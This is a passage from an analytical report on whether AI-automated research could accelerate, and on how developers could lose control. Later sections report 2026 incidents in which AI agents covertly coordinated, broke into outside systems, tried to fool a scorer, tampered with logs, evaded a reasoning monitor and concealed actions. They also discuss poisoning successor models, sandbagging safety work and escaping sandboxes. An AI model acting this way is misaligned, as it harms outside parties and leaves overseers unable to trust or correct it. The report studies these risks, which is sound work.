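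The skeptics in the project spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their views, which is evidence against the idea that skeptics would worry if they engaged with the arguments. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, because most of the skeptics did not work in AI. The institute had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, and a researcher who has never thought about the question may be easier to persuade. The superforecasters' record doesn't settle who was right, because nobody has a record of predicting events like these.

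Someone who is still skeptical or still worried after a long exchange may therefore have understood the argument. Events may not settle the matter soon either, because people with opposite views may expect the same results over the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later panel in which experts and superforecasters mostly predicted similar progress in AI but disagreed deeply, in their written explanations, about the reasons.

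## Would automated AI research speed itself up? Models and measurements, 2013 to 2026

Surveys show how many researchers expect AI to speed up its own development, but not whether they are right. Good and Chollet argued about acceleration without measuring it, and Solomonoff's model left out the possibility that research gets harder. Since 2013, researchers have tried to identify, and then measure, a quantity that determines whether automated AI research would speed up or slow down.

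### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much intelligence an AI system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction in a reactor grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1.

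In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round adds. Most later models of AI research left out the time per round until Ord addressed it in 2026.

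Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI. He used it to separate three positions:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Most problems take exponentially more computing power for each further gain, so a million copies of a genius would achieve little more than one.
- In a "combustion", k is just above 1. The world economy has grown at a roughly steady percentage for decades, and AI would raise that percentage gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
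- In an "explosion", k is far above 1. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before. Yudkowsky also repeated his 2008 point that AI systems, unlike people, could improve their own design.

Yudkowsky defended the third position. His evidence from evolution suggests that better minds need not get drastically harder to produce, but it doesn't give a value for k, and engineers don't work the way evolution does. More usefully, he proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it assumes and say which historical facts would refute it, and economists have since done much of this.

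### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones had published a suitable equation in 1995, in a study of economic growth. The supplement to the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues applies it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

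The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, the same researchers achieve the same percentage gain every year, as Solomonoff assumed. If β is 1, their percentage gain halves each time A doubles.

Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labor is proportional to software quality. We can write this as E = m · A, where m is a constant. Substituting it into the equation gives:

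dA/dt = m^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = m^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the extra labor multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

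Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace of software progress. The table compares their example with one in which λ is 0.91 and nothing else changes, so r is 0.90.

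| | λ = 1.40, r = 1.39 | λ = 0.91, r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd doubling | 3.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 months | 5.9 months |
| 9th doubling | 0.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Time for all nine | 17 months | 54 months |
| Growth rate afterward | More than 10 times the starting rate | About half the starting rate |

When r is 1.39, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The equation reaches infinity about two months later, which is not a credible forecast. When r is 0.90, progress slows gradually, and software still becomes about 500 times better in four and a half years.

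The value λ = 1.40 is odd, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Other versions of the model rule this out by capping λ at 1. With that cap and r still at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. This difference is modest, so the example depends much more on r than on λ alone.

Both columns of the table also start from today's pace, although automation could bring a large jump at the outset. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output could match the work of 20 million human researchers. They put the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

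*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argued that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden then added the initial speed-up from full automation to the model. They assumed that this speed-up would be between 2 and 32 times, with a 60 percent chance that progress would then accelerate further. They also assumed that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. They ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges and estimated a 60 percent chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and a 20 percent chance that ten years would.

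A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The commenter objected that many of the inputs were guesses, and that half the inputs to one related estimate came from asking five laboratory employees. The criticism is fair, because simulations show what the guesses imply but don't make them more accurate.

### How well anyone knows r

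The values in Chan and colleagues' example come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill compared research effort with how fast software had improved in three areas of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning were less favorable to acceleration because both included values below 1. One ran from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71.

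Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because Ho and Whitfill think both their data and their model have serious flaws. Data on language model papers miss work in other fields that language models later used. Residual connections, for example, are standard in language models and owe much to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

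They also tried another method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. By their figures, software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while computing grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r comes to about 0.96, on the opposite side of the threshold from the first method's result.

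Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true value of r could be lower or higher. If hardware stayed fixed, r might be lower than in the past, because software improved while companies were rapidly adding chips. Some improvements, such as the transformer design behind current language models, also help much more at large scale. But r could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. A smarter system might also contribute more than the same increase in the number of ordinary researchers would.

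### Thorstad and the pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in today's money produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. He also cites computer chips against Bostrom. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems, not the researchers.

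He is right about the pattern, but the growth equation already includes it as β. The pattern doesn't settle the question, because ideas can get much harder to find even in a field where r is well above 1, as his own example shows. Chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so r for chips was about 5. That effort included equipment as well as labor, and r for labor alone would be lower.

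Thorstad has a stronger argument against claims that depend on growth lasting. A well-known 1960 model of population growth fitted past data but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Chalmers had pointed out that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person but designed something vastly better than an average person could. Thorstad similarly replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

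How much this matters depends on how long acceleration has to continue. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will become as superior to people as people are to mice, which would take many rounds of improvement. An intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it requires much less improvement. In their example, r has to stay above 1 for about nine doublings, a 500-fold improvement. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows whether that would happen before or after those nine doublings.

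Thorstad also argues that exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. The chess and Go results have the same problem as Felten's argument, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. But Thorstad can fairly ask believers in an intelligence explosion what they mean by intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips has increased 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

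### More researchers but no more chips

Waiting for experiments would hold back automated researchers less if better thinking could replace experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps progress no matter how many researchers there are.

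Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the mix of computing and staff that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek chose between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other. They found σ = 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible.

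They then changed one assumption. Because tests on small models may reveal little about large ones, they counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero means extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

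These opposite answers come from the same 27 yearly observations, some of which are rough. For example, Whitfill and Wu used a report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training. If that ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. When they calculated computing prices differently, the higher estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. The study shows that an explosion depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, but it can't determine how much that is.

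Ho and Whitfill consider a case between these extremes, with σ equal to 1. Extra labor always helps in this case, but r must be multiplied by labor's share of research effort. If that share is one third, their central estimates of r fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Progress in the worked example would then slow down instead of accelerating.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* gives the main reply, which is that better algorithms also let experiments run on fewer chips. If a test that used to need 1,000 chips needs only 500, a company can run twice as many tests without buying more chips. This works if experiments can stay the same size, but not if useful experiments have to keep up with the company's largest models, because the company will use the same savings to train more capable models and the experiments will have to grow too.

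Even a firm ceiling on the speed of software progress might be high enough for an intelligence explosion. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83. Under that formula, unlimited superintelligent labor using today's chips would make software progress about 30 times as fast as it is now. Whitfill and Wu would not call that an explosion, because they use the word for growth without limit. But it easily meets Chan and colleagues' definition, since a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days.

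### Tasks that people still have to do

The basic equation also assumes that AI systems do all of the research. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast. If people still have to do even a few research tasks, those tasks could limit the speed of the whole process.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built a model in which this problem never fully goes away. AI systems can improve by learning to do more of the tasks (capability) or by doing their existing tasks with less computing power (efficiency). Neither is enough alone, because the tasks still done by humans become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

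The bottleneck is looser if extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for scarce work on human ones, as Tadepalli assumes. If AI did 90 percent of the tasks and had unlimited computing power, research in his model could be up to about 370 times as productive as with people alone, compared with ten times in Thorstad's example. Human researchers would all move to the remaining tasks, and AI would do the automated ones thoroughly enough to make up for some of the shortage of human work.

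An explosion in this model requires improvements in both capability and efficiency to have returns above 1. Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both were above 1 in 49 percent of his simulations. He found that the largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

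The 49 percent is a poor basis for planning because it comes from a model that leaves out the computing needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's problem could still prevent the explosion. The more useful result is that AI research could keep accelerating even if people always did some of it, as long as their share shrank quickly enough.

Acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If the code that runs on the chips achieves 50 percent of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. After that, further progress has to come from parts that are harder to improve. They also write that narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms run faster, could accelerate without the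 broad ones that matter to the economy. This is especially likely where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right.

### Why the time per generation matters

Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. In their example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, which would be impossible if every doubling needed a new model with a three-month training run. To keep that pace, each new model would have to deliver about six doublings.

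Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this changes the mathematics as well as the timetable. In the usual growth equation, which is continuous, every tiny improvement immediately helps make the next one. Real AI systems improve in steps, and Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go around the loop once.

Suppose each system builds a successor, and the gain in ability equals the square of the builder's ability. If the first system has an ability of 1, its successors have abilities of 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. At three months per generation, these five generations take 15 months. The continuous equation for the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one generation, when the step-by-step version has reached only 2.

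The step-by-step version eventually outpaces any exponential, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. Its generation time is fixed, so only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The curve can have a vertical asymptote, a date at which it reaches infinity, only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough, for example from four months to two, then one, and so on. Solomonoff's infinity depends on that kind of shrinking, which Ord thinks is very unlikely in practice because some steps will always take a minimum amount of time.

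Even without steps, growth can be faster than exponential and stay finite. For example, a quantity that squares itself every year goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Its percentage growth keeps rising, but its value is finite in every year. Ord gets this kind of growth from the equation dA/dt = A · log(A), which could apply if each researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

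These papers define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, and both are about 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' example because β is close to 1. But if λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, the ratio would be 2 and Ord's exponent would be 1.3.

Supporters of a software-driven explosion can answer that generations will get shorter. Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms would also speed up training runs, and Chan and colleagues point out that developers can keep improving a model after its main training. Ord accepts that some loops take only seconds, as when an agent rewrites the program that gives it tools and instructions, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI,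 adds that checking each new system may require more resources.

Ord guesses that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle into much faster exponential growth once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year. His results are therefore a good argument against predictions of infinite growth, but not against the fear that AI will advance too fast for people to correct mistakes.

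### What the companies have measured

AI has taken over a large part of the work of AI research. According to figures that Chan and colleagues collected, AI wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, reports that AI plays some part in 90 percent of Anthropic's work. An OpenAI employee said that OpenAI had largely automated the training of new experimental models. AI systems run the experiments under human direction and correct much of their own work.

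METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a system succeeds at half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubled about every seven months at first and, according to Chan and colleagues, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, AI systems will manage research projects of several months by mid-2028. But METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, so this is a long extrapolation. Ord adds that the horizon could become infinite without the system becoming infinitely intelligent, since it would only mean that the system never failed at the kinds of task tested.

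None of these figures measures the rate of progress. Suppose writing code takes up 30 percent of the time between an idea and a finished result, and AI starts to write all of it instantly. AI's share of code is now 100 percent, but research is only 43 percent faster, because the other 70 percent of the time goes to choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. The share can't rise past 100 percent, while an intelligence explosion needs productivity to keep rising. And when code becomes easy to produce, people ask for code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, which raises AI's share without necessarily improving anything.

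According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually strong results of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

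Yet in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This may not contradict the October report. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal while progress merely keeps its usual pace. A steady index is therefore evidence that Google had not reached an intelligence explosion by October, but it doesn't show that AI was contributing little.

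Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring the feedback. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale, and ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each point raised productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The feedback is thus about 60 percent as strong as needed, and it seems to be getting stronger.

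This is the best available evidence that an intelligence explosion had not begun by September 2026, but the calculation is rough, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Ord points out that measurements over a limited range can't prove that an explosion will or won't occur, because returns can rise or fall later.

Better data would help, and the companies have most of it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much computing power the laboratories use to run AI systems for research. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on the method and what they include. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. If researchers with few chips found nearly as many improvements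 that also worked in large models, the strongest current objection to acceleration would be much weaker.

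## How developers could lose control, and what the incidents of 2026 show

Faster research is dangerous only if something goes wrong that people don't repair in time. The misdirection and failed correction premises cover this part of the argument, and neither requires unlimited growth. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, a company that now has a year between two big advances would have about five weeks. Researchers have described several ways a developer could lose control in such a period, and these can be compared with incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

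### When people stop checking the work

Researchers who read code and examine odd results sometimes notice faults that nobody was looking for. They have fewer chances to do this as AI systems take over the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million automated researchers. If OpenAI had 1,000 people checking them, and each person could keep up with ten, people would see 0.05% of the work.

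They could still learn a lot from a random sample. If one piece of work in a thousand had a certain fault, a sample of 10,000 pieces would contain about ten examples. But they would almost certainly miss a single decisive act, such as one change that disables a monitor. Sampling also works only if the checkers can recognize faults, and people who haven't designed a training run for two years may not be able to. New staff may never have designed one, so a company can't fix this quickly by hiring more checkers.

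Developers could use AI systems to check each other, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A checker with the same training as the system it checks may miss the same problems. Bengio's 2019 objection to LeCun also applies, because a system optimized strongly enough to satisfy a fixed judge will find what the judge misses.

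The faster research moves, the more progress a company gives up by waiting for careful checks. If research runs at ten times today's pace, a company that waits a week for its reviewers gives up as much progress as it now makes in ten weeks, and it may fear that a rival won't wait.

### Faults that pass to the next system

OpenAI already uses AI agents to help train, test and secure its future models. An agent with an unintended aim could pass it on to them, for example by giving slightly higher marks to answers that fit the aim, or by leaving out test cases that would expose it. Chan and colleagues call this "poisoning" the development of successors. This can also happen by accident. A grader that mistakes confident answers for correct ones will train its successor to sound confident, and if that successor grades the next generation, the error can grow.

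This gets more dangerous when generations follow each other faster, because developers have less time to test each one. The number of chances for a fault to arise stays the same if reaching a given level of ability takes the same number of generations at any speed. Suppose one generation in ten acquires a serious fault, and three months of testing would catch nine out of ten such faults, while two weeks would catch only half. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one fault gets through is about 10 percent with three months of testing per generation and 40 percent with two weeks.

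These numbers are invented. AI could speed up testing as well as training, for example by running thousands of test conversations at once. But it can't do much to shorten a test that depends on the outside world, such as finding out whether a system's business advice still looks good a year later. Developers could also keep an older, well-studied model as the grader instead of having each generation grade the next, but the older model might not understand what the newer ones were doing.

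### Systems that act outside their limits

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what an agent's actions can affect. To become hard to stop, an agent would have to escape the sandbox, run a copy of itself on computers its developer doesn't control, and find enough computing power to keep running. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines this could lead to "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

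People have a chance to intervene at each of these steps. The best defense at present may be that leading models need many expensive chips, which makes a runaway copy hard to hide. A software-driven intelligence explosion would weaken that defense. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software becomes about 500 times as efficient, so a system that once needed 500 servers could run on one.

### A short lead and a stolen model

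Chan and colleagues also worry that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. They cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by four months. If the leading company then worked ten times as fast for four months while everyone else kept today's pace, it would end up more than three years ahead.

A rival government that expected this might threaten the leader or attack first. It might also steal the model's weights and so get the results of years of research at once. The thief could later lose control of the stolen system, because it would have good reason to remove safeguards that slow the system down and would probably lack staff who know the system's faults. The original developer could also cut its tests short because it fears theft or falling behind.

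Stolen weights are less useful to someone without chips. During an intelligence explosion, a copied model would be out of date within weeks unless the thief could also run automated research. The most worrying thieves are therefore large states and rival companies, which are also the hardest to keep out.

If only a few people can use a model, it is harder to steal, but outsiders are also less likely to find out that it is misaligned or that its owners are using it to gain power. Chan and colleagues propose testing such models on isolated networks and placing independent auditors inside some companies. A company could do both, although each auditor with access is another person a spy could recruit.

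### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when the company was training research models that it didn't plan to release. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate found a way to leave messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. One team noticed part of this in late May. When the company dealt with a related security problem in early July, the people in charge did not know that agents were communicating. They fixed the problem, unintentionally wiped the agents' message board, and restarted a set of cybersecurity tests.

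In these tests, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. By July 8, agents that were stuck had set up a new message board. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and got back onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. Over the following week, they gained full administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research computing.

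Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI noticed its own connection to the break-in only on July 19, when a security alert went off. On July 20, it found evidence that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to Forlini, they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, not to steal the answers to the test, as is commonly said. The agents could already produce the answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning showed that they expected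 the scorer to reject answers obtained this way. The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. The scorer that OpenAI actually used didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

The agents behaved much like Wiener's war-game machine. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment, and that these attempts became more common during the run. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead gained access and collected information for the group, as one would expect from instrumental convergence.

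The agents also influenced each other. One hesitated because it judged that running code on an outside company's system was unauthorized. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. The refusals are encouraging for anyone who wants AI systems to check each other, but they did not prevent the attack.

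OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the main model and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who respond to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

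OpenAI already had monitors of this kind but had not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That suggests the incident was avoidable, though OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. OpenAI also found that the main model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

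The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and they studied events only up to July 13, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported. They therefore missed most of the week in which agents got into OpenAI's own research computing systems. That week matters more than the attack on Hugging Face for anyone worried about a system tampering with its successors.

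### Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, the earliest from January 2026, in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given them access. Anthropic found that each model had worked alone, pursued only its assigned task and did not try to hide what it did.

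At first, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation for the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the incident and added signs that the targets were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever allowed it to continue.

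An internal research model did better in the actual incident, stopping as soon as it concluded that its target was real. But it carried on in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks the stop may have been luck.

These results bear on the failed correction premise. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case when Anthropic tried it on the records, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors and filters caught it. A company would therefore have missed the worst of its incidents if it had relied on reading its models' reasoning alone, but probably not if it had several different defenses.

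The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for the British government. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten of those runs. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

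In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused the code. AISI shut the tests down within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm. It emphasizes that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and that it can't be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

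When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found no concealment in its own incidents, one of which involved the same model. So finding no concealment in one set of tests is weak evidence that a model won't conceal its actions in another.

AISI thinks very hard tasks push models toward breaking rules, and in some runs a mistake in the setup made the task look impossible without breaking them. OpenAI's unsolved tasks fit this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because in some of AISI's runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside the limits.

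### What regulators did

California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers of leading models to report critical safety incidents. A state official told lawmakers in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, which noted that the law covers only certain kinds of incident outside an evaluation. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether any of the state reporting laws applied to the attack. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and members of Congress asked OpenAI for records but received little.

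OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but it now asked California to strengthen the law. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought this might also help the company by hindering competitors. In Washington, the White House's technology adviser received a briefing. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have the Commerce Department accredit AI auditors, according to Lieu's office.

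The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The companies could face fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened during tests.

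California and the EU both have rules that deal mostly with AI systems that companies have released, but much of what could go wrong in automated research would happen inside the company before any release.

### How much the incidents show

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposed a scale for warning signs (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). At level 1, the signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, attempts to correct the system no longer work. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, which suggests level 1, but it also fits much of the description of level 4. It is hard to place because the scale does not allow for a test that extends outside the laboratory.

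The incidents are good evidence for a limited form of misdirection. Capable agents pursued a score by means that nobody had intended, against real companies and people. This weakens an objection that a skeptic could fairly have made in 2025, that none of the 19 studies Uuk and colleagues reviewed carried over well to real-world use. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found an agent with a long-term plan of its own, as Bostrom's treacherous turn requires. Even the OpenAI agents that worked for the group did so while trying to pass a test.

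The evidence on failed correction is mixed. OpenAI took 11 days to notice what its agents had been doing since July 8, and it had missed earlier signs in May. Once it knew, it could stop the tests, and it did not report that any agent had prevented this. By the definition used here, OpenAI lost control of those agents for a while and then regained it. If AI progress had been 30 times as fast, those 11 days would have brought as much progress as about 11 months do at today's pace.

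No system was improving itself in any of these incidents, so they are no evidence for the acceleration premise. They are also hard to generalize from, because the evaluators had asked the agents to break into computers and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. An agent that is told to hack a practice target and then hacks a real one has violated an important limit, but it has strayed less from its task than an agent that hacks a real target after being told to improve a training program. Nobody can calculate from these tests how often agents doing AI research would exceed their limits.

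### Can AI do the safety research?

Developers could reduce all of these risks if AI sped up alignment research as much as it sped up everything else. They may well need the help. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 post quoted by Axios that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

That help is useful only if the agents report their results honestly. Chan and colleagues write that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5 would also damage research, because an agent could interpret unclear results in whichever way allowed it to finish its task.

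Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new way of detecting deception, and the agent quietly does a poor job and reports that the method failed. The researcher may then drop a method that works. In ordinary research, a colleague might try it again a year later, but in an intelligence explosion, the systems it was meant to check would already be in use by then.

Good's condition that the machine be docile was circular in the same way. There is still some hope of avoiding this circularity, because people can check some kinds of results without trusting whoever produced them.

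Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem of this kind. They cite an April 2026 paper by Wen and colleagues on "weak-to-strong" research, which asks how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. Researchers study this as a small-scale version of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They can score a solution by how well the stronger model answers questions with known answers, so an agent can try many ideas and see which ones help.

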